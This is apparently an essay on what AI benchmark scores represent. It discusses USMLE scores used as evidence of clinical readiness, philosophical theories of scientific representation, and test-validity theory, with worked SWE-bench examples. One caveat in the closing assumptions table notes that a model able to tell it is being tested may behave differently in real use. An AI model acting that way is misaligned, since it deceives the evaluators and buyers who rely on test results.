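The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is more thoroughly licensed, both in Boesch's sense and legally, than any AI benchmark discussed so far. Two organisations own it, and one of them represents the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards. According to its student brochure, USMLE (2024), more than 350 volunteers from medical schools, clinical practice and licensing bodies write the questions. Editors and measurement specialists review the questions and discard any based on outdated practice.

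All this work licenses the exam for a narrow purpose, which is to help state boards decide whether to grant someone a first licence to practise. Candidates typically take the last of the exam's three parts, called Steps, after starting a residency, a period of supervised work as a doctor. The boards don't need the questions to cover everything a doctor does, because candidates also have to get through medical school. *The United States Medical Licensing Examination*, an article about the exam, says that licensing authorities are the exam's primary intended users but that others commonly use it too.

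### An exam score as proof of clinical ability

In July 2023 OpenEvidence (2023), a company that makes AI for doctors, announced that its system had scored above 90% on the USMLE. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, said that if the system worked alongside a physician in a clinic, a patient's life might depend on the knowledge behind any one of the extra correct answers. He did not say that the score proved the system was ready for patients, but a hospital that bought it on that assumption would be using the exam roughly as the rogue scientist uses the Lotka-Volterra equations.

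The exam's owners had already objected to similar claims about ChatGPT. In a statement that February, USMLE (2023) pointed out that the studies had used practice questions, some from an unaffiliated company. The studies also left out questions with pictures or heart sounds, and the computer simulations of clinical work. The owners concluded there wasn't enough evidence that AI could pass.

AI systems have improved greatly since then, and OpenEvidence later reported a score of 100% on an official sample exam, without the questions that contained images. A perfect score on the complete exam would still not extend the licence. The medical boards accept the exam as evidence about people who have trained as doctors. When such a person picks the right diagnosis from a list, the boards can reasonably assume that she has also examined patients and knows how to ask a colleague for help. They have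 no such background to rely on when software picks the same answer. (OpenEvidence's later announcement was mostly about helping people to learn medicine, which is much closer to what the exam is for.)

A rogue use can still lead to a true conclusion. In one version of Ruyant's example, the traveller with the wrong map reaches her destination in New York by luck. Similarly, a system that does well on the exam might be excellent in a clinic. But the hospital couldn't cite the care that went into the exam as a reason to expect this, because its designers were making a test for something else.

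Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, asks whether a bad result for OpenEvidence's system would have led people to dismiss the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine or to see a weakness to fix. If a company can stipulate what a score represents after seeing it, it can accept good scores as evidence about clinical work and dismiss bad ones. Licensing makes this harder, because the community settles the proper use of a test in advance.

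### Comparing systems and buying one

A less obvious misuse is deciding what to buy based on a benchmark that researchers accept for comparing models. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product development who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. The sample was small, mostly male and entirely in the United States, so the interviews can't show how common any opinion is, but they do give a fairly detailed picture of the norms these people followed.

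The interviewees agreed that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. That was often enough in research, where one interviewee said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy work wanted more. A low score could stop a project, but a high score didn't guarantee that anyone would release the system. One software developer had never seen a company make a critical decision based on a benchmark. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is worth tracking from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

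Suppose a hospital manager wants software that summarises patients' notes, and picks the system at the top of a public leaderboard. In Ruyant's terms, she is using the leaderboard to represent her own hospital's work, while its general status is a tool for comparing methods. Ruyant also suggests treating the target of a representation as a set of purposes rather than an object. This helps here because the manager and the researchers might agree that the benchmark is about summarising medical notes, but want to use it for different purposes. The researchers have licensed its use only for comparing methods.

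She has to decide which system is best and whether it is good enough to use on her patients. The benchmark's licence nearly covers the choice between systems, although she would still have to assume that the ranking holds for her hospital's notes. It doesn't cover the decision to use one at all, because even the best system can leave out too many allergies.

Although one might object that buyers have always used benchmarks, this history mostly supports the distinction, because the early buyers also wanted to know which product was better. Hardy and colleagues recount that the first benchmarks measured the performance of computer hardware, and that people used them to choose between a growing number of products. Government buyers in particular had to compare vendors fairly.

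The manager could create a licence for her own purpose. Several of the interviewees had built internal benchmarks because the public ones didn't match their use. She could ask her staff to choose a varied set of the hospital's own notes, agree on which omissions would be dangerous, and decide what score is good enough before anyone runs a system. Her benchmark would have no status outside the hospital, but it would be a better basis for the purchase than the public leaderboard.

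### Whose licence counts

For the Lotka-Volterra model, the relevant community is fairly clear because the scientists who build models of predators and prey also study the animals. With AI, one group often builds the benchmark, another works with the system, and a third is affected by the results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists engineers who want quick feedback on a design, decision-makers choosing a model, and operators and regulators who need to know whether it is ready for use. It also includes the journalists who report scores and the annotators who write and label the test cases.

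The case for the benchmark's builders is that they know how the scoring program works and are best placed to notice that a model has seen the answers in training. They also keep the test the same for everyone. One researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed said that with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". If every hospital changed the tasks to suit itself, nobody could compare results. But builders often know much less about the setting they are trying to represent. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) warns that technically capable developers may lack the knowledge, whether from study or experience, to identify what to measure.

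Practitioners know the work. One policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that it is very hard to build an evaluation of a task you can't do yourself. He had experts help write the grading rules, and built a system that let them change a rule and see how the grades changed. Another interviewee said that the relevant community should help choose the metrics as well as the tasks. This seems right, because someone who has never worked on a ward may not know which mistakes are harmless.

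"Practitioners" can still be too narrow a group. In Science News' interview *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji discusses her and her colleagues' criticism of using medical exams as AI benchmarks. They object partly because the exams draw on physicians' knowledge, and so don't properly represent what nurses and other staff know. Every doctor in a hospital could approve a benchmark that leaves out much of the hospital's work.

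The people affected by a system may know about harms that neither builders nor practitioners see. *ImpactBench* notes that several widely reported cases of harm from AI developed over many interactions rather than through a single response, and the person who had those conversations may be the only one who saw the pattern. Affected people also have a claim to decide what counts as a good result. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) considers images of the material culture of places such as Kerala, in India. Several images might all be technically accurate, and technical or professional expertise cannot settle how members of a community want other people to see them. The paper argues that taking part in the evaluation lets them decide this themselves.

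*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes a way to combine these kinds of authority. Researchers would keep their overall metrics but pair each one with at least one evaluation in which affected communities and users decide what evidence matters and what success means. But participation can be a formality. *The Right to AI* (2025), which looks at nine participatory projects, says it remains contested whether such projects change who makes decisions or merely support existing plans. If a company consults patients and then ignores them, it is misleading to say that patients licensed its benchmark.

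Ruyant's definition makes a benchmark's status relative to a community, so the same test can be an accepted way of comparing models among machine-learning researchers and have no standing among nurses. Someone who wants to rely on a score has to choose whose approval matters, and the choice should depend on her claim. The builders' approval is enough for the claim that one model beats another on a fixed set of tasks. If she claims that a system will do a nurse's work acceptably, she also needs nurses to agree that the tasks cover that work, and patients to have some say in what "acceptably" means.

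Even so, each group has authority over only part of what she needs to know. People who stammer can tell a company which transcription errors make its software useless to them, and the company would be foolish to overrule them. But until they try the software, they can't predict how often it will make those errors any better than the company can.

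## The view that a benchmark must fit its target

On the fit view, a benchmark represents a deployment context because it matches that context. People may have good reasons for approving a benchmark, but their approval doesn't make its tasks resemble the work they stand for. Philosophers have understood this match as a likeness, a shared structure, or a capacity to support conclusions. They were writing about scientific models, and the examples below extend their accounts to benchmarks.

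The simplest version holds that one thing represents another if and only if the two are similar in the relevant respects and to the relevant degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. One is that everything is similar to itself, yet few things represent themselves. Another is Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn a picture of him.

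For benchmarks, the view's most serious problem is that it leaves no room for misrepresentation. If a benchmark of short, clear bugs is too unlike a bank's work to represent it, then it can't misrepresent that work either, just as a street map of Leeds isn't an inaccurate map of Lisbon. The Encyclopedia therefore requires any account of representation to allow for misrepresentation.

### Likeness in stated respects

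The philosopher Ronald Giere kept similarity but changed its role. *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere 2004) argues that a model represents something only when scientists use it to do so, and describes this activity as "S uses X to represent W for purposes P". S is a scientist or group of scientists, X is usually a model, and W is part of the world. One way scientists can represent a target is to pick out features of the model and claim that they are similar, to some degree, to features of the target.

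Giere's example is James Watson's tin and cardboard model of DNA. Watson claimed that the model was similar to DNA in physical structure, not in material. Its angles didn't exactly match the bonding angles that researchers later found in samples of DNA, but they were close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix.

This version allows for misrepresentation, because a scientist can falsely claim that a model is similar to DNA, and the claim is still about DNA. It also lets the user of a benchmark make specific claims that she can check. She might claim that the issues in SWE-bench take engineers about as long to fix as the issues on her own project, and that her maintainers would agree with the test results on at least nine fixes in ten. It is hard to know how to check the claim that a benchmark is "realistic".

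The main objection, which the Encyclopedia makes to any version that includes the user's purposes, is that similarity no longer explains why the model represents its target. Giere nearly concedes this when he writes that exploiting similarities is "probably not the only way" to represent something with a model. Toon (2012) also argues that Giere's account doesn't capture what scientists do when they use a model to represent the world.

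This view also makes every dissimilarity look like a fault. The Encyclopedia points out that similarity theorists have trouble explaining why deliberate simplifications can help scientists learn. The automated tests in SWE-bench make it less like a live project, but they apply the same criteria to every system and cost little to run. Without them, researchers couldn't easily compare hundreds of systems.

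### Sharing a structure

Other philosophers have tried to make the match exact by borrowing from mathematics. In their sense, a structure is a set of objects with relations between them, and nothing else about the objects matters. A model $M$ is isomorphic to a target $T$ if some function $f$ pairs each object in $M$ with exactly one object in $T$, leaves none out, and preserves every relation. For a relation between two objects, this means that

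$$R_M(a, b) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad R_T(f(a), f(b)).$$

A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil, so an engineer could study one to learn about the other. If SWE-bench were isomorphic in this way to the work on a live project, each task would match one job, and one task would be harder than another exactly when its matching job was also harder.

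One objection is that if isomorphism were enough for representation, every pendulum would represent every such circuit, and vice versa. Mathematicians also studied curved geometries long before Einstein used them, and nobody thinks that Bernhard Riemann thereby discovered general relativity. As with similarity, philosophers can avoid these results by adding a user who claims that the isomorphism holds, but then the user, rather than the isomorphism, picks out the target.

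Isomorphism is also too strict for most models. Some philosophers have therefore turned to partial isomorphism, which lets a model leave undefined whether certain relations hold. This helps with omissions, such as how SWE-bench barely tests the design of new software. It is less clear how it helps with distortions, as when astronomers treat the sun as a perfect sphere. SWE-bench contains distortions too, since some of its tests reject fixes that a maintainer would accept.

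Perhaps the most serious problem for benchmarks is that isomorphism holds between two structures, but a software project doesn't come already divided into objects and relations. A manager could count tickets or hours, and a system that handles 60% of the tickets might save only 20% of the hours if it mostly fixes the easy ones. She could choose the project's ticket log as the structure to match, but the log is itself a representation of the work. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that data are products of inquiry and that people should judge them by how well they serve particular purposes.

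### What a competent user could infer

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez gives up the search for a single relation that connects all models to their targets. He proposes two conditions that every scientific representation must meet but doesn't claim that they are sufficient.

The first condition is that the model's "representational force" must point to the target. This is his term for the model's capacity to lead a competent and informed user to think about the target, which depends on how people intend to use the model. The same spiral staircase could lead one user to think about a spring and another to think about DNA. The second condition is that the model must allow such a user to draw specific inferences about the target that she couldn't have drawn equally well from any other sign.

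Suárez illustrates the second condition with an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge. An engineer can learn about the bridge by studying the graph. People could also adopt the graph as an emblem of Edinburgh, which is near the bridge, but they wouldn't learn anything about the city by studying it. He also imagines using two pens to stand for ships and a sheet of paper for the sea. By moving the pens, he can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. If the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, he can't infer this. Both arrangements are equally easy to stipulate, so they must differ in what a user can infer from them.

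Suárez can also explain misrepresentation, because a user can draw an inference correctly and still reach a false conclusion. His example is a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at the Queen's parade, from which a competent viewer might well infer, wrongly, that he is British. Suárez distinguishes this kind of inaccuracy from mistargeting, or taking a model to be about something it isn't, as Ruyant's traveller did with the map of Mexico City.

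Contessa objects that Suárez doesn't explain how users get from the model to their conclusions. Suárez leaves this open on purpose because he thinks the answer varies from case to case and a general theory shouldn't try to supply it. That may be reasonable for a general theory, but it doesn't much help someone with a benchmark score. She already knows she can draw some conclusion about software work from a score of 60%, and wants to know which one.

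Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) argue in *Scientific Representation* that a model represents a target only if scientists can justify inferences from the model to answers to questions about the target. To justify an inference, scientists have to interpret the parts of the model, derive the result properly, and make sure that nothing else they know defeats the conclusion. These requirements are a good checklist for anyone using a benchmark. As a definition of representation, though, the account brings back the problem of misrepresentation, because a benchmark too poor to justify any conclusion about real work wouldn't represent that work at all.

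### Frigg and Nguyen's four conditions

*The turn of the valve* (Frigg and Nguyen, 2017) gives the clearest account of how a model can be wrong. The account is called DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. It develops an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, who distinguished representing something from representing it *as* something. For example, a caricature that represents Churchill as a bulldog denotes Churchill, displays features we associate with bulldogs, such as relentlessness, and ascribes them to him.

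Frigg and Nguyen's main example is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of tanks and pipes that economists built around 1950 to model an economy. They ask the reader to imagine economists at Guatemala's central bank in 1953, after a large American buyer of chicle gum has threatened to stop importing it. The economists close the valve marked "exports" and watch what happens. The flow marked "income" falls, the water rises in a tank marked "surplus balances", and a graph of interest rates goes down. (The bank does seem to have bought a machine, but Frigg and Nguyen warn that there is no public record of what it did with it.)

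Someone has to interpret the machine before it can model an economy. The economist Bill Phillips let the flow of water stand for the flow of a commodity and chose a scale, on which one cubic inch of water might represent a hundred tons. Under a different interpretation, the same machine could model students moving through a school system. People can also extend an interpretation, as economists did when they eventually decided to treat the machine's frequent leaks as money escaping into the black economy.

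Once the machine has an interpretation, it represents Guatemala's economy if it meets four conditions. First, it has to denote that economy, which it does because the economists use it to stand for the economy. Second, it has to exemplify certain properties. An object exemplifies a property if it has the property, at least under the interpretation, and the context draws attention to it. A paint company's sample card exemplifies a shade of red but not its rectangular shape, although it would exemplify the shape in a geometry class. The machine exemplifies the fall in income that follows a fall in exports, but not its height of two and a half metres.

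The third condition is that the machine must come with a key. A key is a rule $K$ that converts the properties the model exemplifies, $P_1, \dots, P_n$, into properties that someone might ascribe to the target, $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$:

$$K(\{P_1, \dots, P_n\}) = \{Q_1, \dots, Q_m\}.$$

Frigg and Nguyen suppose that the economists, who knew the machine wasn't exact, converted each interest rate it produced into a range of 4% either side. Finally, the economists have to impute at least one of the converted properties to the target. They conclude that Guatemala's interest rate will fall within that range.

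Maps have the most familiar keys. If Paris and New York are 29 cm apart on a map with a scale of 1:20,000,000, we can use the key to work out that the cities are 5,800 km apart. Other keys are much harder to find. Engineers measure the resistance that a model ship meets in a tank of water, but they can't simply scale it up in proportion to the ship's size, because the water's viscosity affects small objects disproportionately. A key can also be the identity rule, under which the user ascribes the model's property to the target unchanged.

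### How a model can be wrong

DEKI leaves room for misrepresentation because none of the four conditions requires the imputed claim to be true. In Nguyen and Frigg (2022), *Scientific Representation*, a stunt planner has to work out how fast a car must go to jump across Tower Bridge while its two arms are partly raised. She imagines a perfect sphere flying between two slopes in a vacuum. If the bridge has length $l$, each arm is at angle $\alpha$ and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the lowest speed that gets the sphere across is

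$$v = \sqrt{\frac{g\,l\,(1 - \cos\alpha)}{\sin 2\alpha}}.$$

For a bridge 60 metres long with its arms at 20 degrees, the required speed is about 27 kilometres an hour. But suppose the planner measured the angle wrongly and the arms are really at 40 degrees. The sphere would then need about 43 kilometres an hour, and a driver who trusted the first figure would fall into the Thames. The planner's model represented the jump even with the wrong angle, so its result was a dangerous mistake about the jump. Nguyen and Frigg add that even an empty barrel could represent an ocean liner, though not accurately.

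Frigg and Nguyen agree with Callender and Cohen that in principle anything can serve as a model of anything else. On their account, a benchmark can represent its target without matching it. But to be a reliable representation, one from which people draw true claims, it has to match the target, given the key.

The Encyclopedia reports Millson and Risjord's objection that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. The objection is fair, since a company could adopt a key that turns every score above 50% into "ready for use", and its benchmark would still meet all four conditions. The company would need separate evidence that the key is a good one, but DEKI is still useful for identifying exactly which claim about the target needs that evidence.

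### The missing key in a coding score

Frigg and Nguyen developed DEKI for physical models and suggest that it also works for other kinds of model. Applying it to SWE-bench Verified separates several steps that people usually take at once.

Suppose a system scores 60%, and an engineering manager wants to know how useful it would be on her project. She uses the benchmark to denote the work of fixing issues on that project. The score exemplifies one property of the run, the share of tasks on which the system's fix passed the tests. The run has many other properties, such as how long the system took and how readable its code was, but a leaderboard that shows only the score doesn't draw attention to them.

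The manager is interested in a different property, which is the share of fixes that a maintainer would accept. To get from one to the other, she needs a key. Let $p$ be the share of fixes that pass the tests, $a$ the share of those passing fixes that a maintainer would accept, and $b$ the share of failing fixes that a maintainer would accept anyway. The total share that a maintainer would accept is then

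$$q = ap + b(1 - p).$$

The $b$ term accounts for tests that are too strict, like the one that required the exact wording of an unstated warning message. For illustration, if $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.05, a score of 60% becomes an acceptance rate of 44%.

This covers only the difference between tests and maintainers. The manager's project also has a different mix of work. If half of it is bug fixes, accepted at a rate of 44%, and half is new features, accepted at 20%, the overall rate is 32%. She would have trouble getting the 20% figure from SWE-bench Verified, because most of its tasks are bug fixes. Finally, she has to impute the result to her project by concluding that its maintainers would accept about a third of the system's changes. That conclusion may be false, but it is specific enough for her to check.

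Benchmark scores are commonly published without such a key. Neither the original SWE-bench results nor OpenAI's figures for the screened tasks come with a rule for converting them into a rate of accepted work. Readers who want to apply these figures to their own projects therefore have to supply a key themselves. The easiest is identity, which assumes that a model that solves 60% of the tasks would also solve 60% of real issues. METR thought this reading worth testing, which suggests that people do interpret scores this way.

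The step is easy to miss because of the ambiguity that Liu noticed in talk about models. In SWE-bench, an issue is "resolved" when its tests pass, but on a live project it is resolved when a maintainer has accepted the fix. The Phillips-Newlyn machine has a similarly ambiguous label, "income", on one of its pipes, but nobody is likely to forget that the pipe contains water. A benchmark task is easier to confuse with the real thing because it was once a real issue.

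Identity isn't always the wrong key. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord give the example of someone who infers that a hurricane will hit New Orleans because that is where it makes landfall in the model. They describe this as a special case, since scientists often have to transform a model's result before applying it. They also point out that it is a real inference, which goes beyond the evidence even though the words stay the same. In the coding example, identity gives the right answer if maintainers accept every passing fix and reject every failing one, or if the two kinds of disagreement happen to cancel out. (METR's finding that maintainers would not merge many of the passing changes rules out the first possibility.)

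Some evaluators supply part of a key. NIST, for example, puts a larger margin of error on generalized accuracy than on benchmark accuracy, which is roughly what Frigg and Nguyen's economists did with their 4%. But that key covers only other questions of the same kind. The manager still has to work out what accuracy on those questions implies for her maintainers.

### Adequate for whom, and for what

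How good a key has to be depends on what somebody wants to do with the result. The philosopher Wendy Parker makes this dependence central in her work on climate models. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she argues that when a climate model's output agrees with observations, the agreement doesn't confirm the model itself, but it might confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a case in which climate scientists gave certain models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

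Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Suppose the manager uses a benchmark to predict that maintainers will accept 60% of a system's fixes next month, and they do, but only because the month's issues were unusually easy. The benchmark was adequate in that instance, but she would be unwise to rely on it again. Someone deciding whether to buy a system usually needs a benchmark that is adequate for a type of use.

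Parker argues that a good match with the target isn't enough for either kind. The model also has to suit the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. An extremely accurate set of equations may explain nothing to people who find it too complicated to follow. Or suppose the manager's engineers send each rejected fix back to the system with comments and let it try again, while a rival company accepts or rejects the first attempt. The same benchmark score could then be close to the success rate at one company and far below it at the other, even if their code were identical.

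Errors in different parts of a model can also offset each other, so correcting one doesn't always improve a prediction. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests from SWE-bench, which roughly doubled GPT-4o's score. The screened tasks were surely better for measuring what GPT-4o could do with a clear request. But live projects are full of vague requests, and maintainers reject fixes for reasons that the tests don't cover. Someone using the identity key might have made a better forecast with the original benchmark, because its unfair tests would have partly made up for the absence of the maintainers' extra demands. We can't determine from the two scores alone whether this was so.

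Joel Katzav worries that Parker's standard is too demanding for climate models, since scientists will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate. He proposes that they ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that this is still an assessment of adequacy, but for an easier purpose. Benchmarks can also be used for easier purposes. If the manager can't defend a forecast of 32%, she might still use the score to show that a system can fix some bugs of a certain kind, or to rule out systems that fix almost none.

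### Ranking systems and forecasting failures

Ranking is often easier than forecasting. Parker discusses a computer model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which Haasnoot and colleagues wanted to use to screen and rank water policies up to 2100. The model had to be accurate enough to compare the policies and fast enough to test many of them within a five-year programme, but it didn't need to reproduce every flood in detail.

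Suppose three coding systems are tested on SWE-bench Verified, and the illustrative key from earlier holds for all of them, so maintainers accept 70% of passing fixes and 5% of failing ones. For simplicity, suppose also that the live project has the same kind of issues as the benchmark.

| System | Fixes that pass the tests | Fixes maintainers accept | Failure rate forecast with the identity key | Real failure rate |
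|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 44% | 40% | 56% |
| B | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| C | 40% | 31% | 60% | 69% |

The benchmark ranks the systems correctly, so it is adequate for choosing between them. But the failure rates a reader would forecast from the scores are all 9 to 16 percentage points too low. The benchmark is therefore inadequate for someone deciding how many engineers to keep on hand to deal with bad fixes, unless she also knows the key.

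A ranking requires much less information than a forecast. It is correct under any key that assigns higher acceptance rates to higher scores, as long as the same key holds for every system. In the formula above, this only requires $a$ to be greater than $b$, meaning that maintainers are more likely to accept a fix that passes the tests than one that fails. A researcher can reasonably believe that without knowing either number, but the manager needs both to forecast a failure rate.

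In this example, the forecasts also become less accurate as the systems improve. A system that passed every test would be forecast never to fail, but maintainers would still reject 30% of its fixes. Very high scores may therefore mislead buyers the most about how often a system will fail.

Rankings can also be wrong if the relationship between benchmark score and performance in deployment differs between systems. Suppose system B writes much tidier code than system A, and maintainers accept 90% of B's passing fixes but only 70% of A's. B's overall acceptance rate is then 47.5%, higher than A's 44%, although B has the lower benchmark score. Memorisation can also distort rankings, since it can raise some systems' scores more than others'. By 2026, this had made SWE-bench Verified doubtful even for ranking the best systems.

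The manager can estimate a key by what Parker calls direct testing, which means trying the model on a sample of her intended uses. She might give system A 200 issues chosen at random from her project and ask the maintainers to judge the results. If they accept 64 of the fixes, the acceptance rate is 32%, with a margin of error of about six and a half percentage points. She no longer needs the benchmark for system A, since she has measured what she wanted to know. But she now has a rough idea of what acceptance rate a benchmark score of 60% corresponds to on her project, which may help when a new system comes out. She can't assume that her maintainers will accept the same share of the new system's passing fixes, so she should have them judge at least some of those too.

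## The view that only inferences from scores can be valid

In the coding example, the same score of 60% helped the engineering manager choose between three systems but misled her about how often their fixes would fail. Psychologists who design tests have known about this problem for decades, and many have concluded that a test is never valid or invalid in itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some inferences from a test can therefore be valid while others are invalid.

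This has become the profession's official position. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition used by three American professional associations, in which validity is how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. By this definition, the claim "SWE-bench Verified is valid" is incomplete because it leaves out what someone concludes from the score and how they intend to use it.

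Cronbach and Meehl did accept that success with one inference can support another. One of their examples is a questionnaire that compares a student's interests with those of people in various occupations. If thirty of its scores had predicted careers as its underlying theory implied, it would be perverse to have no confidence in the thirty-first. Similarly, if a benchmark had correctly predicted how many fixes maintainers would accept on thirty software projects, a manager would have some reason to trust it on her own project. But her trust would depend on those thirty checks and on a reason to think that her project is like the others.

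### What it takes to measure an ability

Some inferences from tests need very little theory. Scores on a block test might predict a worker's output on an assembly line, which an employer cares about even though she doesn't care whether the worker can manipulate blocks. Test theorists call the outcome she wants to predict the "criterion". She can check the test by comparing workers' scores with their output.

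Other inferences concern a construct, an ability or tendency that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) One interpretation of this correlation is that the test measures proneness to anxiety. Another is that it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat more when they fail.

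More evidence can help decide between these explanations. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this pattern if the test measured anxiety, and it makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. We learn what anxiety is by learning which laws it figures in, and we have reason to think that a test measures anxiety if its scores behave as those laws predict. People who disagree about the network will also disagree about the evidence. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same findings can convince the first that a test does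 not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Two AI companies that mean different things by "reasoning" could disagree in the same way about whether a benchmark measures it.

They also suggest checking an interpretation by intervening. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A developer could check a coding benchmark the same way, by training a model on tasks in the style of SWE-bench and seeing whether its work on live projects improves along with its score.

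In 1989 Samuel Messick moved the emphasis from the construct to the inference, as Michael Kane did later. On Kane's approach, someone who wants to rely on a score first writes down the conclusion she wants to draw and every assumption it requires. She then collects evidence for and against each assumption. The result is a validity argument, a stated chain of assumptions and evidence leading from the score to a conclusion or decision. Kane compares its steps to the spans of a bridge, because one weak span can make the whole bridge unusable.

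Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, reject this view and treat validity as a property of the test. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because differences in temperature make the mercury rise and fall. If reasoning ability does not exist in an AI system, no benchmark can measure it, however strongly the benchmark's scores correlate with other scores.

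The causal account answers a different question from the manager's, although it is appealingly simple and it does seem odd to say that a test measures something that doesn't exist. A thermometer validly measures temperature, but a doctor can still be wrong to infer malaria from a high reading. Even if a system's coding ability caused its benchmark score, the manager would need to know whether the same ability would produce work that her maintainers accept. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, with the causal account explaining what validity is and the argument-based account explaining how to establish it.

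### Networks or arguments for AI abilities

Companies now claim that their models can reason, and it isn't obvious which of these accounts we should use to judge such claims. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's. The causal account requires evidence that reasoning is a real attribute of a language model. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside models, but have not convincingly done so for an ability as broad as reasoning. Kane's account avoids this problem, but Freiesleben thinks it does too little to help researchers define reasoning.

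Freiesleben therefore recommends drawing up the network before writing any test. A possible starting point is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported psychological theory of human abilities. It groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad capabilities, such as reasoning, and places a general factor above those capabilities. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a weighted average for reasoning. If the theory holds for models, reasoning scores across many models should rise and fall with working memory scores and have little relation to emotional intelligence scores.

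If the scores don't follow this pattern, either the benchmarks or the theory may be at fault. Some studies suggest that language models break the pattern by doing very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because benchmark design is still immature, and cites a review of 445 benchmarks as evidence that many of them measure irrelevant abilities. This approach is also more practical for AI than for people, because researchers can run the same model on as many benchmarks as they like, while psychologists can't easily give the same volunteers fifty tests.

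Kane's defenders have a good reply, and Freiesleben already concedes part of it. Kane agrees that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network, so a defender can accept the whole procedure and treat the network as one of the assumptions in the argument.

She could add that many claims about deployment don't involve a construct. The manager wants to know how many changes her maintainers will accept, which she can count. A network might also fail to help the manager, because a model's scores on sequences, syllogisms and memory tasks could be related exactly as the theory predicts even if the model couldn't handle a vague request from a customer. Freiesleben does say that anyone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score should check that the score correlates with skill at tax forms. But a follower of Kane would ask for the same check,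 and it doesn't depend on what "reasoning" means.

Freiesleben is right, however, about claims that really are about reasoning. People who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to have the other abilities of good human reasoners, and a validity argument can't prevent this unless someone has said what "reasoning" covers. It seems best to use networks for claims about general abilities and Kane's approach for the step from a score to a particular use.

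### Writing out the assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into a schema for benchmarks:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measurement, the scores of a set of models $F$, while $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw and $A$ is the set of assumptions she needs. In the formula, the measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. To apply it, she states the inference, lists the assumptions, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. She may have to repeat these steps several times.

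In the coding example, $M(F)$ is the fact that a system passed the tests on 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and $I$ is the manager's conclusion that her maintainers would accept about 32% of the system's changes. The table lists the assumptions in $A$. Generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization are Freiesleben and Zezulka's names for common steps, while the assumptions about coverage and conditions are specific to this example.

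| Step | What the manager assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization, to more tasks of the same kind | The system had not seen the fixes, the tasks are a fair sample, and 500 are enough | The number is adequate, with a margin of about 4 points either way. But models had seen some of the fixes, and OpenAI did not draw the tasks purely at random |
| Extrapolation, to her own code | The system passes tests as often on her private code as on 12 public Python projects | Doubtful, since models may know the public projects well |
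| Conceptualization, from "passes the tests" to "acceptable" | Her maintainers would accept 70% of passing fixes and 5% of failing ones | The numbers are illustrative, and only her maintainers can supply real ones |
| Coverage | Half of her work is new features, and maintainers would accept 20% of the system's attempts | Her records show the share of features, but the benchmark says almost nothing about the 20% |
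| Conditions | The system has the same tools and number of attempts as in the test, and behaves in the same way | She can check the tools and attempts, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use |

If all these assumptions are true, the 32% figure follows by the same arithmetic as before. If any of them is false, the true rate might still happen to be 32%, but the score no longer gives her a reason to think so.

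Using the schema doesn't by itself justify an inference. Anyone can get the conclusion they want by assuming that systems do exactly as well in use as on the benchmark. The schema helps because it makes them write that assumption down, where others can see that they have no evidence for it.

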